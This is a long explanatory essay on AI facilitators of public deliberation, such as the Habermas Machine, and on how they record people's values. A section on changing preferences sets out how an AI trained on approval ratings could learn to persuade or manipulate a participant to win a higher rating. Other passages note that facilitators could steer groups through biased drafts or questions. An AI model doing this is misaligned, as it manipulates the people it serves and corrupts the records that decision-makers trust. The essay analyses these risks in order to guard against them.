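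They rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people who had done the same activity, and then rated it a third time. No AI took part in the discussion.

Li and colleagues measured the quality of the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on features such as how well people justify their positions, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.31 is a modest effect, which means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot helped groups whose members disagreed at the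 start but had almost no benefit for like-minded groups.

The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and did the scoring, so it might have favoured the kind of argument it had encouraged. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. On a sample of 108 messages, human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.70 overall, but only 0.05 on respect for the groups a policy affects. Most messages got the same score on that feature, which makes a high correlation hard to get. Participants who used the chatbot were also more likely to look up information elsewhere, as it sometimes suggested, so part of the improvement may have come from what they found.

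Even a perfect measure of discussion quality wouldn't show that people had expressed their values more truthfully. Li and colleagues describe two participants who strongly opposed facial recognition at the start and at the end. One had used the chatbot, wrote balanced messages about privacy, consent and public safety, and scored 7.40. The other had reflected in writing and scored 3.80 with short comments, including one about local police stalking their wives and exes. Despite the lower score, we arguably learn more from the second participant's messages about what that person feared.

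### Did the chatbot change what people thought?

The chatbot seems to have changed when people moved more than how far they moved:

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

During the discussion itself, people who had used the chatbot moved by an average of 0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for those who had watched the video. (The stages don't add up to the total because some people moved one way and then back.) A developer who compared views just before and just after the discussion would therefore conclude that it had less influence in the chatbot groups, even though people in both conditions moved about as far overall. To avoid this, the developer has to record people's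 initial views before the AI does anything.

Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. The average direction of change was also similar in all three conditions, which supports their interpretation. But averages can't show whether each person ended up where they would have without the chatbot, or whether they changed for the same reasons.

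About one in six people in the video group also changed their rating, even though the video had nothing to do with the policy. Some may have kept thinking about the briefing, but others probably just picked a slightly different number the second time. So if Gwen goes from 4 to 5, an AI shouldn't assume she has learned something.

A participant's reasons can tell us much more than their ratings. In one conversation, a participant supported the Medicaid rule at 5 out of 7 because they thought people who want help from the government should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how the rule would work in practice, and later how it fitted with the participant's own remark that health leads to wealth. During the discussion, the participant said that the rule might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work, and afterwards rated it 4. The ratings alone do not show that the participant kept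 the principle but came to doubt the policy, which would matter a great deal for predicting their view of another benefit.

Li and colleagues also found signs of group polarisation. In the 88 groups without opposing views, members' average distance from neutral rose during the discussion from 2.08 to 2.39, out of a maximum of 3. In the 303 mixed groups, it rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a difference that could easily be chance. Like-minded groups became more extreme whether or not their members had used the chatbot. The researchers didn't assign people to like-minded groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

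### How can we tell learning from conformity?

People can change their minds because of a good argument, but also because of manipulation, bias or a wish to agree with the majority. When a group's views converge, we can't tell from that alone which of these was the cause. For example, agreement rose among users of the Habermas Machine, but either persuasion or conformity could produce that result. Continued disagreement doesn't show that people have failed to learn, either. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which greater knowledge sometimes made individuals' views more polarised.

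A change of mind that lasts may be a sign of learning. If Colin returns to opposing the charge as soon as he is away from his neighbours, he may only have been going along with them. But he may instead have forgotten the argument that persuaded him, as perhaps happened to some of the voters in Dallas. A researcher could remind him of the argument in private a few months later and ask for his view again. If he changes his mind a second time, conformity is a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues gave their last survey straight after the discussion, so their results can't show whether any of the changes lasted.

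A facilitator could also show Colin how his view changed, for example that he changed his mind after hearing about the discount or just after three other people had said yes, and then ask whether he endorses the change. If he does, that counts in favour of his new view. His approval isn't conclusive, since some of Yun and colleagues' participants accepted explanations of their values that had little evidence behind them, and a biased facilitator could describe the cause in a flattering way.

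The most informative test is probably whether Colin's choices follow his reasons. If the discount persuaded him, his support should fall when the council removes it, and it shouldn't depend much on what his neighbours think. Researchers could tell some people that the discount had gone and others that most of their group had switched sides, then compare the effects. A strong response to the second message would suggest conformity, although Colin might reasonably treat the opinion of a neighbour who knows a lot about transport as evidence. Some evidence from real discussions is encouraging. Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,793 people at 19 US town hall meetings, in which people changed their opinions in response to arguments rather than through ideological polarisation. Opinions were most likely to change when people thought the discussion was well informed.

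A developer can keep more than one of the four targets, but the reasons for each change seem the best one to build on if the AI is going to guide new decisions. The developer can use them to explain why Colin's view changed and predict when it would change back, and Colin can point out where they are wrong. The developer should still store his views before and after the discussion, with dates, to check whether his stated reasons fit what he did. Ideal reflection is harder to use as a target, but it can help the developer decide which questions to ask. For example, if Colin's view depends on how many low earners drive into the centre, the council can find out and tell him.

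## Is what the AI learns too thin?

A developer can build on people's reasons only if the system has recorded them, and critics argue that most systems record too little. A thin account of someone's values covers only what they approve of, while a thick account also covers why, in which situations, and what would change their mind. Critics find thinness in the sentences a group agrees on, in how a system collects people's views, and in how it stores them. Each complaint needs its own answer, because a developer could address one without addressing the others.

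### One sentence, five meanings

Suppose an AI mediator drafts the sentence "Any congestion charge must be fair", and all five residents accept it. The council then asks whether low earners should be exempt.

| Resident | What a fair charge means to them | Exempt low earners? |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | People pay for the pollution they cause | No, though she'd accept a discount |
| Tomas | Drivers pay for holding up the buses | No, though he'd accept a discount |
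| Gwen | Nobody pays until they have a decent bus to take instead | Yes, for now |
| Colin | The charge takes no larger share of income from the poor than from the rich | Yes |
| Ruth | If there has to be a charge, everyone pays the same | No |

An AI that had recorded "all five value fairness" could not have predicted this split, but it would have done very well by the usual measures. A personalised reward model that predicted five approvals would have been right about all five. The sentence would also get the highest possible score, 1 × 1, under the consensus formula in Collective Constitutional AI.

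The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of result an incompletely theorised agreement, in a 1995 article of that name. People can accept an abstract principle and disagree about what it requires, as the residents do with fairness. They can also agree on a particular outcome for different reasons. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, and others because a rare plant might contain a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements were often a good thing, since they let people who will never agree on first principles live under the same laws. But they are easy to reach because nobody has to reveal their reasons, which makes them poor evidence of anyone's values.

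The same doubt applies to statements that an AI writes to win approval. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (also known as *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*), Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out that a statement may win approval because it is vague enough to hide disagreement, so approval doesn't show that it makes any real progress. They also suspect that participants in these experiments accept compromises easily because little is at stake.

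A group can choose a vague statement even if nobody wants vagueness. Suppose the residents choose between "Any charge must be fair" and "Any charge must be fair, so low earners should be exempt". Ines, Tomas and Ruth prefer the shorter version, which wins three votes to two, and the council loses the only clause that contained new information.

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* the Habermas Machine's designers warn that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group may produce short, bland statements. There is little sign of this in groups of five, where outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those of amateur mediators. So vagueness looks more like a risk of scaling up than a fault researchers have already observed.

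The designers suggest scaling up in stages. With 1,000 residents, the AI would first write a statement for each of 100 tables of ten people. It would then look for agreement within ten clusters of ten tables, and finally between the clusters. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level. If 40 tables had argued about exemptions but the final statement included only the need for a fair charge, readers could still find the argument in the table statements. However, an AI that drafted the cluster statements from the table statements alone would miss any reasons the table statements left out.

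The best reply to the objection about content is that a system can learn from much more than the final sentence. Five opinions of average length come to about 325 words, and the critiques add more. Colin, for example, might well respond to the draft about fairness by asking "fair to whom?" A developer who keeps only the winning statement is choosing to discard the opinions and critiques.

A statement can also record disagreement. The designers give the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", so the residents' statement could say that they want a fair charge but disagree about whether fairness means equal prices or equal shares of income, which would be far more useful to the council. But someone would first have to raise the question of who pays what, because five people can write about fairness for a whole session without noticing that they mean different things.

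### Does writing to a machine count as deliberation?

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, and some critics think this disqualifies it as deliberation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández examined the norms in the machine's published design and found that its designers judge a process by its efficiency, fairness and scalability. By his count, participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate what the machine has written. In the experiments, a language model wrote the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies.

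Palomo Hernández contrasts this with a 2022 article in which Habermas himself describes consensus as unattainable. In his view, people should argue with a willingness to reach agreement, but they can deliberate well and still disagree. They should also be able to challenge anything, including the topic and the procedure, and to reopen any result later. Palomo Hernández thinks the machine fails on all of these points because it has to finish with an agreed text.

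The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) reports, citing an investigation in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, that DeepMind used Habermas's name without his approval or involvement. The newspaper also reported his view that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. This is a good reason to change the name, but it doesn't show how much the machine learns about people's values.

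Some of the criticisms apply more to the experiments or to an older system than to the machine itself. Palomo Hernández accepts that groups could use the tool on questions they had chosen. He calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, but he bases this on the 2022 system's predicted scores, which the 2024 version replaced with rankings. The designers describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, so a group could reopen the matter at any time.

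The fixed question is a more serious problem for value learning. Ruth may think the council should be discussing how it spends the taxes it already collects. In an open discussion, she could try to change the subject, and her neighbours would learn something about her priorities. With the machine, she could make this point in her opinion, but the drafts would still have to answer the council's question.

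In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods making policy by interacting only with a machine. Sætra argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind them, so a machine that spares people these reactions also removes some of the best evidence of those values. He adds that the experiments didn't measure trust, empathy or mutual respect.

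The designers have a partial answer. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But people can learn about a viewpoint without coming to trust those who hold it, and the designers accept that trust and empathy are largely missing when people never meet. They think this loss matters more in some settings than in others. Two communities trying to end a conflict may need to trust each other, while a committee may only need to agree on the text of a document.

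Lazar and Manuali take a broader view of what might go missing. They judge uses of language models by six things that democracy provides:

- equal standing for citizens
- control over those who exercise power
- a chance to take part in public life
- peaceful compromise between competing interests
- opportunities to change one's views by engaging with others
- better decisions through shared knowledge

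They think summarising public comments could help with all six if the summaries were accurate. They are more worried about AI-written consensus, especially its effect on compromise. Ruth can recount the votes if she loses a majority vote, but if she loses because a language model drafted a statement she dislikes, she can't check how the model produced it. People can inspect the Habermas Machine's voting rule, which answers part of this complaint, but they can't inspect how it drafts statements or predicts rankings.

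Lazar and Manuali also object to systems that extrapolate from people's initial answers and so treat their preferences as static. Asking several rounds of questions would help, but they think that seeing an issue from an opponent's side is valuable in itself, and that no number of private rounds with an AI can replace it. They call AI that facilitates a conversation between people "much more benign", although they expect its benefits to be modest. Their criticism of isolated participation therefore doesn't apply to an AI that runs a live discussion between the five residents.

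Isolation has one advantage for an AI trying to learn values. Participants write in private and their opinions can be anonymous, so they have less reason to say what sounds good. Fewer people would make a remark like Marta's about buses just for show, so the AI could learn more from the same words. Participants in the DeepMind experiments also reported that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

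People may be more honest in private but ask each other more questions about what they mean in a live discussion. A facilitator could get both benefits by collecting private opinions before and after an open discussion, much as deliberative polls do with questionnaires. An AI can learn something from what people write to the Habermas Machine, even if the process doesn't count as deliberation. The machine's specific disadvantage is that Ines can't ask Colin what he means by "fair".

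### What would a thick record contain?

A facilitator could run an excellent discussion and still record the results badly. Edelman and colleagues argue that the two most common formats, preferences and plain text, both leave out too much. Someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships might be ambitious or under pressure from their family, but their preference ranking would be the same in either case because it doesn't include their reasons.

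Plain text can express all of this, but nothing guarantees that it will. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI instructed to "be helpful to users" and a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, and refusing would help them learn. The AI could also explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which to do, so the AI has to rely on patterns from its training.

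Slogans cause a similar difficulty. A participant who writes "family values" may be signaling their political side or may have a detailed view about child welfare. "Fairness," on the residents' list, is nearly as ambiguous.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a broad class of formats with more structure. They want these models to separate values from other influences such as habit and social pressure, to represent norms that people share, and to apply to new situations. They compare the structure to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not what someone can say with it. The approaches they describe impose four kinds of restriction:

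- **Subject:** A value must be part of living well, and not only a means to something else.
- **Practice:** It must come from real situations, for example because people accept it as a justification for acting.
- **Fitness:** It must do a job that values or norms exist to do. Honesty passes because it tends to be useful to different people in different circumstances.
- **Improvement:** It must be better than an earlier value in some way that can be shown, such as by correcting an omission.

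The last of these can help when values conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might realise that they value both as ways of respecting the other person. Respect then helps explain when to be blunt and when to hold back.

There isn't a single agreed format, but an entry for Colin might look like this:

| Part of the record | Colin's entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | Public charges shouldn't fall hardest on people with low wages |
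| Reason | Some of them, such as care workers, have to drive for their jobs |
| Where it applies | Costs that people can't easily avoid, so probably not theatre parking |
| Relation to other values | He'd accept a higher cost if low earners got something valuable in return |
| What would change his view of the charge | A discount, or evidence that few low earners would pay |
| Evidence | His opinion, his critique of the first draft, and the date of each |

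With this record, an AI could make a reasonable guess about free buses or higher rents, and Colin could correct any line in the record. But the AI also has more ways to be wrong, because it has to infer each entry, and models already make many mistakes when they only have to label the values in an argument. The entry "Probably not theatre parking", for example, may only be the AI's guess about a subject Colin has never mentioned.

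The restrictions could also exclude things that matter. Edelman and colleagues mention a view that a system should leave out merely instrumental aims, such as acquiring wealth. A system that followed it might treat Ruth's dislike of new taxes as a slogan, or drop it because she only wants to keep more of her money. Yet that dislike largely explains her vote. Edelman and colleagues say they don't want to favour any particular values, but a format can do so anyway by making some concerns easier to record than others. One remedy would be to store Ruth's objection in her own words and let her decide whether it expresses a value.

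Interviewing people about their values doesn't guarantee a thick result either. The moral graph is a leading example of a thick model, but Lazar and Manuali describe the project behind it as "very lossy compression" because it reduces whole conversations to a few values. A values card is more detailed than a word like "fairness", but it still leaves out most of what the person said.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their co-authors include Tessler and Bakker, who led the work on the Habermas Machine, so some of the people arguing for thick models have built thinner ones. Edelman and colleagues haven't shown that a structured record works better than a well-written paragraph. Written value profiles already help predict how individuals differ, and newer language models may extract more information from plain text than older ones did.

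### When is a thin agreement enough?

The council can make some decisions without a full account of everyone's values. Suppose it proposes to publish yearly figures on who pays the charge and how traffic has changed. All five residents could support this on their own understanding of fairness, so "any charge must be fair" is a good enough basis for it. But that statement can't settle whether to exempt low earners, because the residents' five understandings of fairness lead to different answers.

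A thin agreement can also narrow what is left to decide. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* borrows the phrase "economization on disagreements" for this. Once the residents know they agree on publishing the figures and disagree about exemptions, they can spend their time on exemptions and vote if necessary.

An AI that later acts without consulting the people who reached an agreement has to judge whether the agreement covers each new case. That depends on whether their reasons would lead them to the same answer there, which the agreed sentence doesn't show. So even a system that mostly relies on thin agreements needs a fuller record of people's reasons to recognize when it should stop and ask.

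### How could we measure thinness?

One simple test is to have everyone who accepts a statement privately apply it to several concrete cases, then count how many pairs of people disagree on each. Two residents say yes to exempting low earners and three say no, so six of the ten possible pairs disagree, a rate of 60%. All five agree about publishing the figures, so the rate there is zero. If people accept a statement unanimously but often disagree about how to apply it, the agreement is thin. The AI should then have to predict who will disagree with whom, which it can't do from the statement alone.

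A harder test changes one morally relevant fact and asks whether the AI can predict each person's response. Colin and Ruth both start out opposed to the charge:

| Change | Colin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A survey finds that almost no low earners drive into the centre | More favourable | No change |
| The charge replaces an existing car tax and raises no extra money | No change | More favourable |
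| The signs are green instead of blue | No change | No change |

A system that knows only that both residents oppose the charge has to make the same prediction for each of them, so in each of the first two rows it will be right about one person and wrong about the other, and score two out of four. A system that has understood their reasons could get all four right. The signs are included to detect a system that expects people to change their minds whenever anything changes.

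The table contains guesses, so the researcher would need to ask Colin and Ruth for their real answers, in private and before they saw any predictions. The facts should also be ones nobody mentioned in the session. If Colin had already said a discount would win him over, an AI could predict his response by looking up what he said.

The researcher could also test whether the model predicts better with a structured record like Colin's than with people's opinions and critiques. If it doesn't, that would count against the extra work that Edelman and colleagues recommend.

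Researchers would need to choose the facts carefully. Edelman and colleagues point out that we can't find out what someone values by asking about random pairs of options, because there are infinitely many. To learn whether a person values integrity, we have to know that a choice between truth and kindness is revealing. Similarly, a researcher would think to ask about exemptions only after noticing that "fair" has several meanings. Participants could suggest some of the facts, which would make the test depend less on what the researcher thought of.

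Existing studies cover parts of this test. Participants in the moral graph trial judged whether values cards from one question were wise to use on another, but no AI had to predict their judgments. The Stockholm survey asked people how much certain changes, such as spending the revenue on public transport, would improve their opinion of the congestion charge. A researcher could use this human data to test a model by giving it each respondent's other answers and having it predict which change would matter most to that person. Because the respondents only said how they would react, the best version of this experiment would survey people before and after a real change in the charge.

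## Does the facilitator shape the values it reports?

An AI could record everything the five residents said, with their reasons and conditions, and still mislead the council, because the questions it asked and the drafts it chose to show may have shaped some of what they said. Human facilitators can also influence what groups say, and researchers have measured this influence by randomly assigning facilitators to groups.

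### How much do human facilitators matter?

The island country of São Tomé and Príncipe held public meetings nationwide to discuss how to use its oil revenue. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random, so systematic differences between leaders' meetings could be attributed to the leaders themselves. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) found that in many cases the choice of leader explained over a third of the variation in outcomes.

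They use a simple model to show what this implies. A meeting chooses between two options, and a leader who dislikes the group's choice can reverse it with probability β. If R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that leaders explain, then

R² ≤ β

So if leaders explain a third of the variation, they can get their way at least a third of the time when they disagree with the group. The true figure may be higher. If groups and leaders are both evenly split between the options, R² equals β², so leaders who explain a third of the variation must reverse about 58% of the choices they dislike.

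The leaders may not have changed many minds. In surveys, people's private views showed no significant overall shift except on the tax rate, where the average preference fell from 16% to 11%. Leaders who pulled in opposite directions could have cancelled each other out in these averages. But a leader can also affect the result without persuading anyone, by making people reluctant to speak or by reporting the discussion inaccurately. If a facilitator persuades Ruth to accept the charge, a record of her new view may be accurate, but if she keeps quiet because the facilitator seems keen on it, the record is wrong about her.

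In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) studied 383 people in Tanzania who discussed natural gas policy in groups of about 15. The researchers told facilitators to encourage everyone to speak and never to give an opinion. The groups didn't have to agree on anything, and participants gave their final answers in private. Facilitators' own views had almost no relationship with participants' later answers. The groups also didn't move towards the views of their initial majority, or towards those of their male, richer or more educated members.

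To check whether people held back or facilitators misreported them, Sandefur and colleagues also compared participants' private answers with how the facilitator and an independent note-taker each described the discussion. The descriptions matched the private answers closely. They report that facilitators' views had no relationship with either description, but their figures include one significant result, in which the description leaned away from the facilitator's view.

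The contrast with São Tomé suggests that careful design can limit a facilitator's influence, though the two studies differ in too many ways to show which precautions worked. Staying neutral is probably important. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), students in a class of 107 discussed their own writing and exam requirements before voting on them. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others, chosen at random, made limited comments in favour of one option. Those comments significantly changed students' attitudes and behaviour.

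### What if one model runs every group?

An AI facilitator could follow the Tanzanian rules, but it would be harder to check whether the rules had worked. The studies in São Tomé and Tanzania tested for facilitator influence by comparing groups with different facilitators. A city that uses the same model to run 100 sessions can't make that comparison. If the model nudged every group towards spending the revenue on buses, the sessions would produce 100 similar results, which the council could mistake for strong evidence of what residents want.

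The Tanzanian study has a smaller version of this problem. Deliberation turned participants against paying gas revenue directly to households, which brought them closer to the view of the country's policy elites. They may have been persuaded by good arguments. But every group received the same briefing and could question the same experts, so comparing facilitators couldn't reveal a bias in the briefing or the experts.

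One remedy is to assign groups at random to several facilitators. Suppose 70% of the groups led by one model support a trial of the congestion charge, compared with 40% of those led by another. With enough groups, the council would know that the choice of model had affected the result, but not which model was closer to the residents' own views. For comparison, it could also give some groups a human facilitator and others none.

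Agreement between models would not rule out the facilitator's influence, because the models could share a bias. Companies train their models on similar material. On Habermolt, the opinions written by stand-ins that users ran themselves were also about as similar to one another as those written by the platform's own stand-ins. Agreement between groups led by models and groups led by people would be better evidence that the facilitator did not shape the values.

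### Who chooses the question?

A facilitator can influence the result before anyone speaks through its choice of question, even when the question is neutral in tone. If the AI asks "Should drivers pay to enter the centre?", the residents will mostly discuss the charge. If it asks "How should the city reduce traffic?", Tomas might talk about bus lanes, and Ruth could raise her point about how the council spends the taxes it already collects.

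The facilitator's choice of follow-up questions can also shape the values it reports. Suppose the AI asks Ines three times about her children's health but never asks Ruth why she distrusts the council. Each question may be reasonable, but the record will describe Ines's concerns in detail and reduce Ruth's to a dislike of taxes. A developer could look for this by counting the follow-ups each person received on each subject.

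The most direct remedy is to give participants some control over the agenda. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden that partly did this. Over 1,200 residents first answered an open question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers drew a set of priorities from the answers, and 41 residents discussed them in more depth. The wider public could then comment on the resulting ideas.

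This let residents influence which aspects of social care the smaller group discussed, but not whether it discussed social care at all. Someone also had to turn more than 1,200 answers into a short list of priorities. If an AI does this, participants should be able to see the original answers and restore any concern the AI left out. For example, Ruth could ask her group to add "how the council spends existing taxes" to the list before the discussion starts.

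### Who writes the options?

In the Habermas Machine, members can influence which draft is chosen, but the model determines what the drafts contain. The system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse and, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, only avoided exact duplicates. If none of the 16 drafts includes a matching tax cut, even a perfect prediction of Ruth's ranking can't help her.

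The paper proposes that the drafts, on average, reflect the range of opinions in the group, while individual drafts explore different compromises. If members could correct the machine's predictions, Ruth could fix a mistake about how she ranks the existing drafts, but the draft she wants would still be missing. A simple addition would be to let any member enter their own draft in the vote.

Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options instead of one, because people tend to anchor on the first proposal they see. This helps only if the options really differ. Five statements that all support a charge, with different discounts, would let the residents choose between discounts but not reject the charge.

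The order of comments can also matter. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when they saw comments similar to their own before those they disagreed with. An operator could therefore make a process feel fairer without changing its content. Enríquez and colleagues also report that AI summaries can change with the order of the contributions, so the AI might give Colin's point less weight because he wrote last.

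### A compromise nobody proposed

In one session from the 2024 experiments, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The machine's winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but was mainly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. The revised statements changed only minor details, and by the end, four of the five agreed that the government shouldn't fine people who don't vote.

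We could call this discovery. Someone who dislikes fines but worries about low turnout already has a reason to support the proposal, even if they hadn't thought of it. Good human mediators often make suggestions like this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says an AI might propose plans that no participant has raised, even provocatively, as long as people can criticise and reject them.

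Enríquez and colleagues are more cautious. They distinguish between an AI that finds agreement among positions people have written and one that writes the agreement itself, which they think risks replacing human deliberation. The voting compromise falls into the second, riskier category. But we can't tell from this distinction whether the compromise fitted the participants' values. An AI that only chose among participants' own statements could also steer them by showing some statements more often than others.

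It would help to know what else the group would have accepted. The machine could have proposed a small payment for voting, or compulsory attendance at polling stations with the option of a blank ballot. If the participants would have accepted either just as readily, their approval is weak evidence of their values, and the machine effectively chose the outcome. If they would have rejected both and accepted only the investment in turnout, the machine found something more specific that they shared.

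Researchers could test this by showing similar groups different compromises, chosen at random, and then asking everyone to rank the full set in private. If each group preferred the compromise it had seen first, that would be strong evidence that the facilitator steers people's views. If most groups preferred the same one, the better explanation would be that the facilitator had found a preference they already shared.

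An AI that keeps a record of people's values should note who introduced each idea. "The group supports a one-year trial" could mean that Gwen suggested a trial and persuaded the others, or that the AI suggested it and nobody objected. The council would have more reason to trust the first kind of support, especially if Gwen had explained what she hoped to learn from the trial.

### Why approval can reward persuasion

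Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal version of the warning that an AI can satisfy people's preferences by changing them. They start from the usual fixed reward function R(s, a), for action a in situation s, and add a variable θ for the person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can change. An AI that always tries to satisfy the preferences people have at the time then maximises

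R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T; θ_T)

θ₁ is the person's preferences at the first step, and θ_T is their preferences at the last. If changing these preferences is the easiest way to raise the later scores, the AI has an incentive to do so.

Suppose a facilitator has two ways to win Ruth's approval. It can ask what bothers her about the charge and then write a draft with a matching tax cut. Or it can spend the session talking her round and then present a draft with no tax cut. In this invented example, she would rate the results out of 10 as follows:

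| Whose judgement counts | Ask her, then add the tax cut | Talk her round to the plain charge |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth before the session | 8 | 2 |
| Ruth after the session | 8 | 9 |

A system trained on end-of-session ratings would learn to favour persuading her, because that earns a 9 rather than an 8. This can happen without anyone telling it to manipulate her, as long as its training rewards whatever earns the highest rating. The developer may see the 9 as a sign that the system now understands her better.

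Judging by Ruth's original preferences would remove this incentive, but the facilitator would then gain nothing by correcting a misleading leaflet she had believed. The developer could instead allow only results that Ruth would accept both before and after the session. That would prevent the facilitator from persuading her into a result she would originally have rejected, but it would also exclude any result she came to accept for good reasons.

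Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. They found that each one either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was too cautious. They also found that limiting how far ahead an AI plans can help somewhat. An AI that considers only its next message has less reason to spend ten messages preparing Ruth to accept a draft.

The Habermas Machine is closer to this short-sighted kind of system, since it doesn't plan a series of messages to change people. But it isn't entirely free of the problem, because it learned from rankings people gave after reading the statements. A statement could therefore rank highly by persuading readers as well as by matching their existing views.

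### Looking for agreement or for missing views

A facilitator's goal can also affect the position a group reaches. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI facilitators in online discussions at Delft University of Technology. One summarised the discussion, looked for common ground and suggested compromises. The other looked in a Dutch climate survey of over 12,000 people for a perspective missing from the group, then argued for it using evidence from a prepared collection of documents.

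The participants were 16 master's students in four groups. Each group used one facilitator to discuss compulsory energy improvements for homes and the other to discuss offshore wind power, with the order and topics balanced across groups. Each session had five rounds, each with two and a half minutes of chat followed by a message from the AI.

With the facilitator that looked for agreement, two of the four groups became more extreme in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group where three of the four members initially opposed the policy. With the facilitator that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also said it helped them understand other opinions, though the other facilitator was better at finding common ground.

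If this result holds up, a facilitator that looks for agreement may record conformity as a shared value. Four residents who oppose the charge could leave more strongly opposed because the AI kept summarising what they had in common. But a study of 16 students can't establish this, and Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive". The study also had no sessions without an AI, so the groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway.

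A facilitator that raises missing views still isn't neutral, because it has to decide whose views are missing. In a group that opposed the charge, it could introduce a parent worried about air pollution, a bus passenger or a shopkeeper who wanted less traffic outside. Each would draw out different values. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be biased in choosing and imitating these people. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing the missing views at random from the survey and letting participants reject any that seemed unrealistic.

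The participants' replies could still be very useful for learning values. If the AI gives the example of a care worker who drives between patients, and Ruth says she would exempt the worker, we learn something about Ruth that might never have come up in a discussion with four other opponents. The record only needs to show that the AI raised the example.

### Do AI facilitators actually change people's views?

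AI can persuade people in other settings. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written messages changed people's policy views as effectively as human-written ones, and others in which conversations with an AI changed voters' preferences. The AI in these experiments was meant to persuade, which a facilitator normally shouldn't do. In another study they cite, AI suggestions for rewording messages improved political conversations without changing participants' policy views.

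But even a facilitator that only asks questions may influence people's views. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI prompted people to set out arguments for their position and added no information of its own. Participants' views became less extreme, but they felt just as much in control as people in the other conditions. They may have changed their views for good reasons, but we can't tell from their sense of control whether the AI influenced them.

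People's judgements of fairness can be misleading too. In experiments with chatbots that were equally biased in opposite directions, people tended to see the one that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as biased. The chatbots that agreed also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People in the 2024 experiments considered the Habermas Machine's statements more impartial than the human mediators' statements, but their judgement is weak evidence that the machine's statements were more impartial.

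A model's political leanings could affect what it asks or drafts. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies that found political slant in language models, and others that found models expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those leanings don't necessarily carry over to facilitation. A model might express support for congestion charges when asked for its opinion and still summarise Ruth's objection accurately. To find out, researchers would need to test it as a facilitator, for example by giving it pairs of discussions identical except that the two sides had swapped positions.

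The most relevant evidence from a real mediator is more reassuring. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the Habermas Machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. If the machine had pulled people towards its own position, we might expect groups that received more slanted statements to move further in that direction.

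This is useful evidence against one kind of accidental steering, but it doesn't rule out others. A statement that doesn't lean towards yes or no can still influence people by leaving something out. If every statement had the same slant, the analysis would also have little variation to work with. The researchers weren't trying to steer anyone, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an operator tried to.

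A stronger test would copy Spada and Vreeland's design. Researchers would randomly assign groups to receive either the machine's normal statements or slightly slanted ones, then compare everyone's private views. They would have to tell participants about the slant afterwards. If the slanted statements changed people's views, the council would have good reason to ask who controls the machine's instructions.

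A council that had already decided to introduce the charge could, for instance, tell the AI to ask only what would make it acceptable. Ruth would then spend the session discussing tax cuts and discounts, and the record would list her conditions for accepting the charge without properly explaining why she opposed it. Publishing the instructions would expose this steering. Enríquez and colleagues also favour open-source platforms, where outsiders can check how the software groups opinions. Neither measure would reveal a bias the model had picked up in training, so the council would still need to compare facilitators.

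### Would a human in charge help?

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that human facilitators could have the AI draft statements, then edit them before the group sees them. A good facilitator might notice that a draft had ignored Ruth, or that Gwen had gone quiet after reading it. Participants could also take complaints to the facilitator.

But São Tomé shows that human facilitators can have a large influence of their own. A facilitator who supported the charge might correct only the drafts that leaned against it. One short of time might accept whatever the machine wrote. Keeping the original drafts alongside the edited versions would let the group see what the facilitator changed.

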